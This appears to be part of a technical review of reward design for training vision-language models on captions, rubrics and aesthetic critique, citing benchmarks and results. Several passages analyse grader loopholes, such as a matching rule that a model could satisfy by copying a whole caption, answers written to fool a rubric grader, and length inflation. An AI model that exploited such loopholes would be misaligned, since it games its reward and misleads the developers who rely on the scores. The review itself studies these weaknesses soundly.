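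A second judge model is a weaker audit, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review found that nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. In another, models trained against one judge also fooled a stronger judge reserved for evaluation.

To audit a judge of captions, people would look at the images and check a sample of the answers that the judge graded highly. They could settle whether the lighthouse exists, but careful people disagree about whether a caption should have mentioned it and whether the caption's tone suits the picture.

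## Turning descriptions and open answers into checkable parts

Most captions contain many claims that are as easy to check as whether the image shows a lighthouse. Several recent methods score captions and other open answers on checkable parts like these, so less of the reward depends on a judge's overall impression.

### Scoring a caption by the questions it answers

Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *CapRL++*, treat a caption as good if someone who has only read it can answer questions about the picture. The vision-language model writes a caption without knowing the questions. A language model that can't see the image then answers multiple-choice questions from the caption alone, and a program compares its choices with the stored answers:

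caption reward = correct answers / questions asked

Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a red coat walking a dog on a beach, with a lighthouse on the horizon. The four questions ask for the color of the coat, the kind of animal, the building on the horizon and which hand holds the leash. The caption "A woman in a red coat walks her dog on the beach" answers the first two. If the language model guesses wrong on the others, the reward is 0.5. Mentioning the lighthouse would raise it to 0.75. MoCA applies a similar test to a model's notes, but those notes only have to answer a question the model has already read, while a caption has to cover whatever a question might ask about.

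The language model sometimes guesses right, and it may favor certain option letters. Yang and colleagues therefore draw eight questions per caption, with repeats, and shuffle the options each time. The trained model averaged 48.3 on five image tests with eight draws and 47.3 with one.

Large vision-language models write the questions. A filter then keeps a question only if another model answers it correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. This removes guessable questions, such as what color some bananas are. It also removes questions about details that that model can't see, so the reward can't teach the captioning model to notice them.

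Training with one question per image can be nearly as effective as training with three. In an experiment with 20,000 images, one question per image raised the average from 40.6 to 48.0, and three raised it to 48.5. The model can't predict which detail a question will cover, so even one question rewards it for describing many details.

Because of the same uncertainty, longer captions earn more reward. Without a length penalty, more than 30 percent of the model's answers were so long that the system cut them off. Yang and colleagues added a second reward that is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens (well over a thousand words) and falls to 0 at 3,072.

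The main test was Prism, in which a text-only model answers benchmark questions from captions. Training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average from 39.9 to 48.3, equal to the average of a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family without this training. When the reward was instead a judge model's overall grade, the average rose to 42.5 with one judge but fell to 38.4 with another, which favored very short captions.

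Prism is almost the same test as the reward, so a large gain is unsurprising. Two other results are more informative. On a caption benchmark called HAT, the model's coverage score rose from 59.3 to 73.7 but its factuality score only from 79.3 to 80.5, so the model mostly learned to include more. Yang and colleagues also used the trained model to write new captions for the images in an existing dataset, then pretrained another vision-language model on them. That second model averaged 59.9 on 12 tests, compared with 57.1 for one pretrained on the original captions of the same images.

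In the video version, recall of the reference's facts rose sharply, while the precision of the caption's claims fell:

| Test of video captions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 → 45.4 | 89.4 → 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 → 40.6 | 81.5 → 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 → 54.8 | 80.3 → 70.6 |

Yang and colleagues explain that longer captions contain some invented details, but also true details that are missing from the references and can be counted as errors. Both explanations are plausible, and the reward does little to discourage invention. A false claim lowers the reward only if it leads to a wrong answer, so an invented lighthouse goes unpenalized unless a question asks about the horizon.

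### Comparing captions fact by fact

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCap*, designed a reward that penalizes false claims as well as omissions. A judge model sees the image, the new caption and a reference caption. It looks for facts that only the reference mentions and for claims in the new caption that contradict the reference, then checks each one against the image. If the image shows that the reference is wrong, the new caption should lose nothing. The judge gives three scores from 0 to 10, which form the reward:

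0.05 × correctness + 0.04 × completeness + 0.01 × text quality

Scores of 8, 7 and 9 give a reward of 0.77.

The first references come from the starting model itself, so imitating them would teach it little. Lu and colleagues use a probability argument to explain why they can still help. Suppose an image contains N facts and the reference states m of them, chosen at random. The new caption states c correct facts and makes e errors. The chance that it covers every fact in the reference is

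c/N × (c − 1)/(N − 1) × … (m factors)

and the chance that none of its errors concerns a fact in the reference is

(N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × … (e factors)

These are hypergeometric probabilities, the kind that describe drawing cards from a deck without putting them back. Suppose there are 20 facts and the reference states 5. A caption that omits two facts covers the whole reference with probability 18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 × 15/17 × 14/16 = 0.55. A caption with two errors escapes detection with probability 15/20 × 14/19, which is also 0.55. Omissions and errors always cost the same under these formulas:

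| Omissions, or errors | Chance of passing, reference with 5 facts | Chance of passing, reference with 10 facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

A fuller reference helps catch more mistakes, but a complete and correct caption passes with any reference. In theory, a weak reference can therefore guide a model toward captions better than the reference itself. Lu and colleagues applied this idea in two rounds of training. After the first, they replaced the references with the trained model's captions and trained the starting model again.

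The argument assumes that the reference is a random sample of the facts, which is unrealistic. If the starting model always overlooks small signs in the background, its captions can't be used to check for them. The second formula also misses a lighthouse invented on an empty horizon, because nothing in the reference contradicts it. The judge might still catch the error, since it has access to the image. More fundamentally, no program computes these probabilities during training. The judge's scores only approximate them, so VCap is still a judged reward, though the judge's task is much more specific.

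After two rounds, an 8-billion-parameter model's factuality score on the CapMAS caption benchmark had risen from 76.3 to 86.4 and its coverage score from 71.3 to 74.2. GPT-5.4 scored 82.0 for factuality and 73.9 for coverage. In the HAT results for CapRL++, by contrast, coverage improved far more than factuality.

When Lu and colleagues removed parts of the reward in first-round training, the captions stopped improving on whatever the reward no longer scored. Without the correctness score, factuality was 76.0 instead of 81.5. Without the completeness score, recall on another benchmark was 55.3 instead of 58.8, slightly below where it started. Removing the reference caption eliminated the gain in the CapMAS average, while hiding the image from the judge lowered the average by only 0.5 points, apparently because a list of facts to look for helped the judge more than the image did.

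VCap's training used no questions, but it made the captions more useful for answering them. On four image tests in the Prism setup, the average score rose from 64.65 to 66.58, close to the 66.56 scored by CapRL, the earlier image-only version of CapRL++. The average was 64.70 after the first round of training, so nearly all of the gain came in the second. A text-only model gives the answers in Prism, so these scores measure the quality of the captions more than the trained model's own ability to answer questions. When the trained model answered video questions directly, its score rose on three tests and fell by 0.3 points on a fourth.

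Lu and colleagues also had people check captions of 500 images for omissions and errors. The checkers confirmed 494 errors in VCap's captions and 996 in GPT-5.4's. The researchers used these checks to rank five models' captions. VCap's reward, which GRPO will magnify, agreed with the ranking on only 61.1 percent of pairs, counting ties as agreement, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance.

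### Finding a planted error

A developer can also train on captions without grading any. *ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes detailed human-written captions, averaging 196 words, and uses GPT-4 to change one detail in each. In the beach photograph, for example, "red coat" might become "orange coat". The model sees the image and the altered caption, and must quote the wrong words. A program gives 0.9 if the quote matches the altered words and 0.1 for the correct format. This method produced 875,000 training examples.

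The program accepts extra words around the planted error if the model copies them exactly from the caption. The rule as described doesn't limit the number of extra words, so a model could earn the full reward by copying the whole caption. The smaller of the two trained models evidently didn't rely on this, because it also improved on a test that requires an exact match.

Practice at finding errors reduced the errors in the models' own captions. Wang and colleagues measured this with CHAIRs, the share of captions that mention at least one object that isn't in the image. On 500 photographs, CHAIRs fell from 28.0 to 25.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 26.4 to 21.0 percent for a 72-billion-parameter one. Those drops amount to 14 and 27 fewer faulty captions, so chance could explain the smaller one. Shorter captions also tend to score better on CHAIRs because they have less room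 for invented objects. But the models also improved on general visual tests, by an average of 2.4 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger, which suggests that they didn't just learn to be more cautious.

The training did not improve error detection evenly. The table shows the percentage of planted errors each model found in a set of 607 captions:

| Kind of error | 7B before | 7B after | 72B before | 72B after |
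|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 23.8 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 48.8 |
| Count | 12.5 | 38.8 | 26.3 | 40.0 |
| Spatial relation | 9.9 | 6.2 | 28.4 | 17.3 |
| Text in the image | 45.6 | 21.5 | 54.4 | 25.3 |
| All eight kinds | 21.9 | 35.6 | 42.4 | 43.0 |

Both models lost about half their ability to find errors in text, although the same automatic check scored every kind of error. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in the training data. GPT-4 chose which details to change, and it may have changed text and spatial relations too rarely.

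Wang and colleagues argue that finding any possible error in a caption demands as much perception as writing a perfect one. That seems too strong, because the model can use the altered caption as a guide to what to look for. To check "orange coat", it only has to find the coat and see its color, whereas a captioning model has to notice the coat and decide to mention it. The task also doesn't train the model to notice omissions, because each altered caption still covers everything the original did.

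### Checking one criterion at a time

Many open answers have some parts that a program can check and others that need a judge. Yu and colleagues developed RLR3, which chooses between a program and a judge for each criterion in a rubric.

Several strong models each draft a rubric for a question, and a further step merges the drafts, keeping the criteria that most of them include. Each criterion is either essential or additional and has a weight from 1 to 3. If a criterion requires a definite value, the rubric stores the correct value and specifies a program to check it. The programs compare texts, mathematical expressions, times, lists, boxes and points.

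During training, a language model reads each answer. If a criterion has a program, the language model extracts the value stated in the answer and passes it to the program. For example, if the answer says that a train leaves at a quarter past six in the evening, the language model outputs 18:15 and the program compares that with the stored time. For any other criterion, the language model judges the answer against a written reference and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. In the data used to train this language model, 61 percent of the criteria had a program.

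The rubric may not include a judgment among the values to be extracted. For example, it can't have the extractor report whether the answer correctly describes a man's position and then have a program check for "true", because the extractor would then be judging the answer instead of the program.

Yu and colleagues hide the stored value from the extractor because it might copy that value instead of finding one in the answer. They hide the image from both the extractor and the judge because either could work out the right answer from the image and attribute it to a response that never states it. To test these precautions, they wrote 1,000 faulty answers and measured how often the language model gave them credit they didn't deserve.

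| Grading setup | Correct on normal answers | Wrong credit, no final answer | Wrong credit, plausible wrong answer | Wrong credit, answer written to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR3 | 95.0 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| With the image | 94.9 | 14.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Nothing hidden | 94.6 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| Without program checks | 95.3 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

A developer who tested only normal answers would see almost no reason to hide anything. The differences on faulty answers are modest, but training can repeatedly reinforce an undeserved reward. RLR3 is also far from secure, since it can still give credit to a bluff such as "the option matching the relevant diagnostic pattern", which never names an option.

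The reward is the weighted sum of the criterion scores, unless an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. In those cases the reward is 0, so correct extras can't compensate for a wrong main point.

Before adding the scores, RLR3 rescales them within each group, which widens small differences. For example, if five transcriptions of a sign score between 0.92 and 0.98, their rescaled scores can range from 0.5 to 1. The worst transcription then counts as only partly correct, even though it is good. If it is also the worst on a second essential criterion, the gate can reduce its reward to 0.

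### One photograph, three captions

Suppose a photograph shows a woman running for a train to Leeds as its doors close. Three people are on the platform, including her, and a clock shows 18:15. Here is a short rubric in RLR3's format for a request to describe the photograph:

| Criterion | Type and weight | Stored answer | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says what the woman is doing | Essential, 3 | She is running for the train as its doors close | Judge |
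| Gives the train's destination | Additional, 2 | Leeds | Text program |
| Gives the number of people on the platform | Additional, 1 | 3 | Expression program |
| Gives the time on the clock | Additional, 1 | 18:15 | Time program |

A program can check three of the four criteria, but the one that matters most needs a judge, because a caption can say that the woman is running, sprinting or about to miss her train. The model writes three captions:

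- Caption A: "Three people are on a station platform beside a train to Leeds, and the clock shows 18:15."
- Caption B: "A woman sprints for the Leeds train as its doors close."
- Caption C: "A clock on a station platform shows 18:15. Three people are beside a train to Leeds. One of them, a woman, is running for its closing doors."

Caption A passes every program check but doesn't mention that the woman runs for the train, so the gate sets its reward to 0. Caption B gets 5 of the 7 points, for a reward of 0.71, and Caption C gets all 7, for a reward of 1. Stretching doesn't change these rewards, and dividing by the total weight doesn't affect the advantages, which are −1.36 for A, +0.34 for B and +1.02 for C.

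The gate works well on Caption A. But training reinforces Caption C three times as strongly as Caption B, although C opens with the clock and mentions the woman last. B is arguably the better caption for someone who asked what is happening in the picture. No criterion scores the order of the facts, and none penalizes a false statement outside the rubric, such as an invented suitcase.

### Results with rubrics

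Yu and colleagues compared RLR3 with ordinary RLVR on three sets of visual questions. The starting model averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmarks, including 88.7 on the counting test.

| Training set | Average, RLVR | Average, RLR3 | Counting, RLVR | Counting, RLR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | 87.3 | 93.2 |
| OpenMMReasoner | 76.4 | 78.1 | 89.7 | 90.3 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | 88.3 | 92.6 |

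RLR3 had the higher average each time, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The margin was largest on OpenMMReasoner, although Yu and colleagues write that it was smallest there. On two of the sets, counting scores fell slightly with RLVR but rose by about 4 points with RLR3. Rubrics can score intermediate facts that a reward for the final answer ignores, which may explain the difference. For both methods, the researchers reported whichever saved version of the model did best on these same benchmarks, so the reported gains over the starting model are probably somewhat too high.

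In *V-Rubrics*, a judge checks every criterion. Gemini 3 Pro turned the reference answers to about 50,000 questions into some 353,000 criteria, about seven per question, covering faithfulness to the image, sound reasoning and compliance with the instructions. The judge marks each criterion as met or not without seeing the image, so a mistake in a criterion's wording directly affects the reward.

Some of these criteria describe pitfalls, such as a likely hallucination. If the judge finds one in an answer, the answer loses its credit for the final result and the other criteria. A pitfall criterion could penalize the invented pixel measurements that Vero's judge had trouble with, provided the rubric's author anticipated them.

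The method also varies credit across tokens, whereas GRPO gives every token the same credit. The judge identifies the sentence that supports its verdict on a criterion, and the advantage for that criterion applies only up to the end of that sentence. If a model reads a chart correctly and then makes an arithmetic mistake, the credit for reading the chart doesn't reinforce the mistake. Text before the supporting sentence still gets the credit, so the targeting is rough.

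Adding a rubric produced most of the gain on the MMBench and MMMU tests. Compared with a reward for the final answer only, one combined rubric score raised the average by 1.5 points, and separate, localized credit brought the gain to 1.8. On seven tests of mathematics, charts and logic, the full method averaged 62.45, only 0.5 points more than the final-answer reward, and it scored 2.8 points lower on MathVerse.

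### Complete captions and selective ones

These results don't show that rubrics improve open-ended answers. The 15 benchmarks for RLR3 cover mathematics, charts, documents, counting and general questions, mostly with fixed answers, and none requires a description. The tests in *V-Rubrics* are similar. *Genesis* (2026) uses a rubric to score reasoning steps but still gives the most weight to the final answer. So far, researchers have mainly used rubrics for visual tasks to improve training on questions that already had an answer key.

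The caption methods train description, but they mostly reward factual completeness. VCap's captions in the human evaluation averaged 1,511 words, compared with 372 for GPT-5.4's. Evaluators confirmed about half as many omissions in VCap's captions, but that comparison favors long captions because each caption also served as a reference for the others. They checked facts and didn't say which caption they would rather read.

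One of VCap's published examples shows a flowering tree in front of a plain building. The trained model's caption begins with the tree, but it also mentions what look like ventilation units near the roofline, calls the atmosphere "slightly melancholic", and seems to count one of the three pedestrians twice. A person would have to read several hundred words to learn what the photograph shows.

Lu and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They instruct the judge to pay more attention to main subjects and actions than to background details, and the text quality score covers conciseness. But in the same instructions, they ask for a caption that covers every object in detail, and text quality makes up at most a tenth of the reward.

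RLR3 handles this better because its essential criteria and weights can reflect what matters most. In the train example, the essential criteria correctly ruled out the caption that left out the woman. However, the models that write the rubrics decide what is essential, and they are instructed to "avoid subjective uncertainty". That instruction, or the later step that keeps only the criteria most drafts share, would probably exclude a criterion such as "opens with the most striking part of the scene". Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rubric quality can limit the method, but their main concern is missing visual evidence and reasoning steps.

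Yang and colleagues would reply that a caption's value lies in its use. Their pretraining results support this for captions that will train another model, where exhaustive detail is an advantage. A blind person asking about a photograph would use the caption differently. Lu and colleagues criticize question-based rewards because the questions favor prominent facts over obscure ones, but that bias would partly benefit this person.

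CapRL++ could in principle reward a model for how it selects facts if the questions and the length limit changed. A limit of 30 words instead of 2,048 tokens would force the model to choose which facts to include. If the questions came from what people really ask about their photographs, like those in VizWiz, the reward would favor the facts those people want to know. It still wouldn't score the caption's tone or the order of its facts.

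## Aesthetic judgment and design critique

A person who asks for a critique of a poster wants to know whether the design works, where it fails and what to change. No program can check the whole critique. But researchers can damage a good design on purpose and record what they changed, so that a program can check part of the critique against that record.

### Finding flaws in a poster

An, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?*, built a benchmark called AesEval-Bench this way. They made one to three random changes to professional graphic designs, such as moving an element or switching a font. Some changes did no harm, so several people judged whether each altered design had a particular flaw, and the majority's answer became the stored one. The questions cover twelve indicators of quality:

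| Group | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Layout | Balance, layering, whitespace, alignment |
| Color | Harmony, contrast, appeal, psychology |
| Typography | Legibility, hierarchy |
| Graphics | Quality, relevance |

For each indicator, the model judges whether the design has a flaw, picks the flawed region from four options, and draws a box around the flaw. Among the existing models, GPT-5 did best on all three tasks. Its accuracy was 0.7252 at judging designs and 0.6989 at picking regions, but its boxes had an average IoU of just under 0.20.

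Even 0.7252 may be a weak result. In one ablation, a model trained only on flawed designs scored 0.2072 on the same task. If that model called nearly every design flawed, as such training would encourage, then only about a fifth of the stored answers are "flawed". A model that always answered "no flaw" would then score about 0.79. The box scores have a different problem. The stored box surrounds the element the researchers altered, but if a heading has moved left and unbalanced the poster, a critic could reasonably point to the empty space on the right, which doesn't match the stored box.

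An and colleagues also found that models built for reasoning had no clear advantage. OpenAI's o1 and o3 scored 0.6705 and 0.7105 on judging designs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.6368, compared with 0.7031 for GPT-4o. These scores don't show how rewards for checkable answers affect taste, because the models differ in size, pretraining data and much else, and their developers don't disclose which rewards they used. An and colleagues also count GPT-5 as a non-reasoning model, although OpenAI released it with a reasoning mode. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same questions with different rewards, then test each copy on design.

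An and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning to future work. With 30,000 examples, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 0.6390 to 0.6987 at judging designs and from an IoU of 0.05 to 0.22 at locating flaws, slightly above GPT-5. The ability to locate these flaws therefore depends at least partly on training. Most of the gain in locating flaws came from example explanations that connected each indicator to coordinates in the design. Without them, the IoU reached only 0.08.

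### Newer models and web pages

*AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on web pages. Professional designers rated 1,395 pages from 1 to 5 on eight aspects, and the leading models rated the same pages. The models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.50 to 0.57 with the designers' ratings, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

The models found it harder to diagnose design flaws. They saw each of 660 pages in two versions, one with planted flaws, and had to identify the damaged version, name the design principles it violated and mark where with boxes. Claude Opus 5 identified the damaged version 91 percent of the time, but its full diagnosis was correct in only 24.7 percent of cases, which was still the highest rate of any model tested. The scoring was strict, since a single missing or extra box made the diagnosis wrong.

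The two models tested for sensitivity to flaws, Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Max, gave the same overall rating with and without a planted flaw in 83.5 and 86.4 percent of cases, respectively. This may be partly because some of the flaws were mild. But if a developer used such a rating as the reward for page design, a page with the flaw would usually get the same reward as one without it.

Models also tried to repair the damage by editing the pages' code. Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded 34.2 percent of the time with a screenshot and 33.2 percent without one, so it evidently relied more on the code than on the page's appearance. Giving three models their own correct diagnosis raised their success rates by 9 to 24 points. An incorrect diagnosis lowered Kimi-K3's success rate by 17.5 points compared with no diagnosis.

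The newest models are very good at meeting stated design requirements. In *Design Creativity Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's interface designs met 99.1 percent of the criteria, compared with 98.0 percent for the human reference. However, its overall score on the benchmark was 65.5, compared with 92.3 for the human reference. Criteria can still capture a good deal of professional taste. In *FigmaEval* (2026), rubric scores agreed with professional designers' preferences in 76.58 percent of pairwise comparisons.

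### Critiquing a photograph

In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) studied critiques that have no stored correct answer. They collected 1,227 posts from r/photocritique, a Reddit forum where photographers ask for feedback, and kept the three highest-ranked human critiques of each photograph. Eight open models with 7 to 397 billion parameters, plus GPT-5.5, critiqued the same photographs. The main prompt specified a length of 50 to 150 words.

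Four published examples show how the smaller models, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, differed from the frontier models:

| Photograph and request | Smaller models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A butterfly; apart from the poor focus, how is the composition? | Began with the focus or dwelt on it | Qwen3.5-397B advised on the crop and the flat gray background |
| A blurry street at night; should the focus be elsewhere? | Praised the blur for creating depth | Kimi-K2.6 recommended focusing on the neon sign |
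| Wood-burned art for sale | Praised the shallow focus | Gemma 4 and GPT-5.5 wanted the product sharper |
| A trailer in the dark; is it too dark? | Praised the mood without answering | Gemma 4 answered yes and GPT-5.5 answered no, but both suggested lighter shadows |

The frontier models answered the poster's question and found the real defect, often suggesting the same remedy as the human critics. But they wrote in the same style as the smaller models. In these examples, the models' critiques were 83 to 179 words long, and the human ones were 21 to 84. The models covered most aspects of photography regardless of what the poster had asked, and were encouraging throughout.

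The prompt accounts for some of the critiques' length, but the models still covered many aspects of the images when Ghiasvand and colleagues asked for only 30 to 60 words. With the main prompt, every model discussed composition in at least 97 percent of its critiques, compared with 48 percent for people. Models mentioned mood in 61 to 83 percent of critiques, compared with 10.5 percent for people. These counts come from keyword searches, which miss some plain-language remarks in human critiques, so the true gaps are probably smaller.

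Four judge models compared pairs of critiques, one by a human and one by a model, and chose the more useful one. Critiques from the two smallest models assessed won 9 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the judge. GPT-4o chose them far more often than the other judges did, so a developer who used it as the reward would often have reinforced critiques that Claude Opus 5 judged less useful than the human ones. The judges agreed much more closely on GPT-5.5's critiques, preferring them in 85 to 99 percent of pairs. All four judges chose model critiques less often when those critiques were shorter. The photographers who had asked for help did not take part, so it is unclear whose critiques they would have found more useful.

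The study compares finished models, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning caused their style. A judge that gives thorough, positive answers higher scores could reinforce that style, but the models could also have learned it by imitating example answers.

### Training on human ratings

Taste becomes checkable once people have given it a number. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Essence of Beauty*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to rate photographs from 0 to 1, with people's average rating as the stored answer. Their method, relative-absolute policy optimization, is a version of GRPO whose reward has two parts. The absolute part gives credit for a rating close to the average:

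exp(−½ × (distance from the average / σ)²)

A smaller σ makes the credit fall faster. (The full formula also adds a tiny constant.) The relative part compares the photograph with every other one in the batch and estimates the probability that it is the better of the two:

p = Φ((rating − model's average rating of the other photograph) / combined spread)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the ratings into a probability. The credit is √p if people rated the photograph at least as highly as the other one, and √(1 − p) if they didn't. The relative reward is the average of these credits.

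Suppose people's average rating for a photograph is 0.60. The batch contains one other photograph, which people liked less but the model rates at 0.56 on average. With σ and the combined spread both at 0.1, three sampled ratings earn these rewards:

| Model's rating | Absolute reward | Relative reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 1.13 |
| 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 1.74 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 1.57 |

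The ratings 0.50 and 0.70 are equally far from the average human rating, but 0.70 earns a higher reward because it puts the two photographs in the right order.

Liu and colleagues trained the model on 15,000 photographs from three public collections and tested it on five collections, including two it had not been trained on. The table shows the average correlation between the model's ratings and people's. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of ratings fit a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only their order.

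| Training | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Reward of 1 for a close rating, otherwise 0 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Relative reward only | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Absolute reward only | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Both rewards | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Imitation of written explanations, then both rewards | 0.63 | 0.62 |

For comparison, GPT-4.1 scored 0.52 and 0.55. A program check can therefore teach a fairly small model to predict people's ratings better than a much stronger general model does, but the result depends heavily on the form of the reward. The simple 1-or-0 reward didn't help here, perhaps because it gives a near miss the same score as a large error.

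Han, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AesRM*, used experts' choices between videos instead of average ratings. Experts compared videos that four generators made from about 20,000 prompts, using 15 criteria in three groups: color and lighting, physical realism and sharpness, and camera work. Han and colleagues trained a vision-language model to predict these judgments, first by imitation and then by GRPO. The main part of the reward is one point for each group in which the model's verdict matches the experts'.

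Before training, the model picked the experts' preferred video 59.7 percent of the time. Afterward, a version that gave only verdicts reached 68.9 percent, and one that also explained them reached 69.4 percent. The best earlier aesthetic model scored 56.2 percent on this test, although AesRM had the advantage of training on the same kind of expert comparisons. When Han and colleagues used the explaining version to train a video generator, experts saw noticeable improvements in about 45 percent of its videos.

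Learning taste doesn't have to conflict with learning checkable skills. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that adding visual reasoning examples to a reward model's training left its accuracy on one set of human preferences unchanged at 66.3 percent.

### What an average does to disagreement

Averaging helps when ratings differ because some people were careless, since their errors partly cancel out. But people also disagree for good reasons. In the trailer example, two human critics found the photograph too dark, while the third disagreed and blamed the white bars that Reddit puts around it. If they had rated it 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, the absolute reward would be highest for the average, 0.5, which none of them gave.

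Two photographs can also have the same average score but very different ratings. If everyone gives one photograph 0.5, while half the raters give another 0.2 and half give it 0.8, the absolute reward trains the model to rate them the same. A photographer would want to know that the second one divides people. Majority votes also hide disagreement, because a narrow vote and a unanimous one produce the same stored answer.

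A developer could avoid this loss by rewarding the model for predicting the whole distribution of people's ratings instead of the average, provided the dataset includes the individual ratings. Ghiasvand and colleagues note that an older model called NIMA learned to predict this distribution. A model trained this way would learn how many people dislike a photograph, but it still wouldn't learn why.

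People disagree not only about what a photograph needs but also about whether two critiques say the same thing, which complicates scoring written critiques against references. Ghiasvand and colleagues asked two people to rate, from 1 to 5, how similar pairs of critiques were in substance. The two raters gave the same rating to only 31.8 percent of pairs, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.43, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

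### From a rating to advice

A photographer can't tell from a rating of 0.58 what to change, and a model can learn to rate well without learning to explain. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model trained only by reinforcement learning predicted ratings almost as well as one first trained to imitate written explanations, but its explanations were superficial and generic. The reward depended only on the rating, so a vague remark about vivid colors got full credit if an accurate rating followed. Liu and colleagues illustrate the weak explanations with an example photograph but don't measure explanation quality.

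A model asked to explain a verdict after the fact can invent evidence for it. Han and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the experts' verdicts and brief reasons and asked it to expand them into full explanations for training. It sometimes invented a flaw, such as severe color artifacts in a normal video. They reduced the problem by sampling several explanations and favoring those that agreed with each other.

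Training a model on example critiques doesn't guarantee that it will write useful ones either. In *AesCanvas*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3-VL model on critiques of photographs, paintings and virtual images. Of the 12 models they compared, it had the highest word overlap with the reference critiques. But two people who assessed 100 cases gave its critiques an average quality score of 2.5, compared with 3.9 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These two people did not assess the model before fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that the training made it worse.

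Some researchers now reward advice more directly. In *AesFormer* (2026), a model proposes a plan for improving a photograph. A judge model gives the plan up to 5 points for having the same intent as a reference plan, and up to 5 for being practical and likely to improve the photograph noticeably. Proposing a plan is much closer to critique than giving a rating, but the result depends on the judge model's taste. *Beyond Absolute Scores* (2026) trains a model to predict how a proposed edit would change a photograph's appeal without seeing the edited version, but its later GRPO stage rewards only the ranking of photographs.

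### Whether an image suits its purpose

An attractive image can still be the wrong choice. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that approved a mourning dress as festive evening wear because of its shape and material. They wrote 301 questions about whether an image suits a stated purpose, audience and culture. Claude Opus 5 answered 91.7 percent correctly, up from 72.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

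Four models specialized in aesthetics all scored below 30 percent. Always answering "no" would have scored 62 percent on the yes-or-no questions, but these models answered "yes" far too often. Their low scores may be due more to weak starting models than to their aesthetic training. Two of the four had improved significantly over their starting models, and the other two showed no measurable gain.

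A model can also answer correctly using the wrong evidence. For 100 of the questions, people checked whether the model had identified the decisive visual detail and explained its significance. GPT-5.2 answered 65 correctly and met this stricter standard on 55. ArtiMuse, one of the specialist models, answered 21 correctly and met the standard on 3.

Hu and colleagues started with 1,060 candidate questions and kept only those that met seven conditions, including having a single correct answer. Claude Opus 5's strong result shows that a leading model can make culturally informed visual judgments when the answer is settled, but it is weak evidence about questions on which informed people would disagree.
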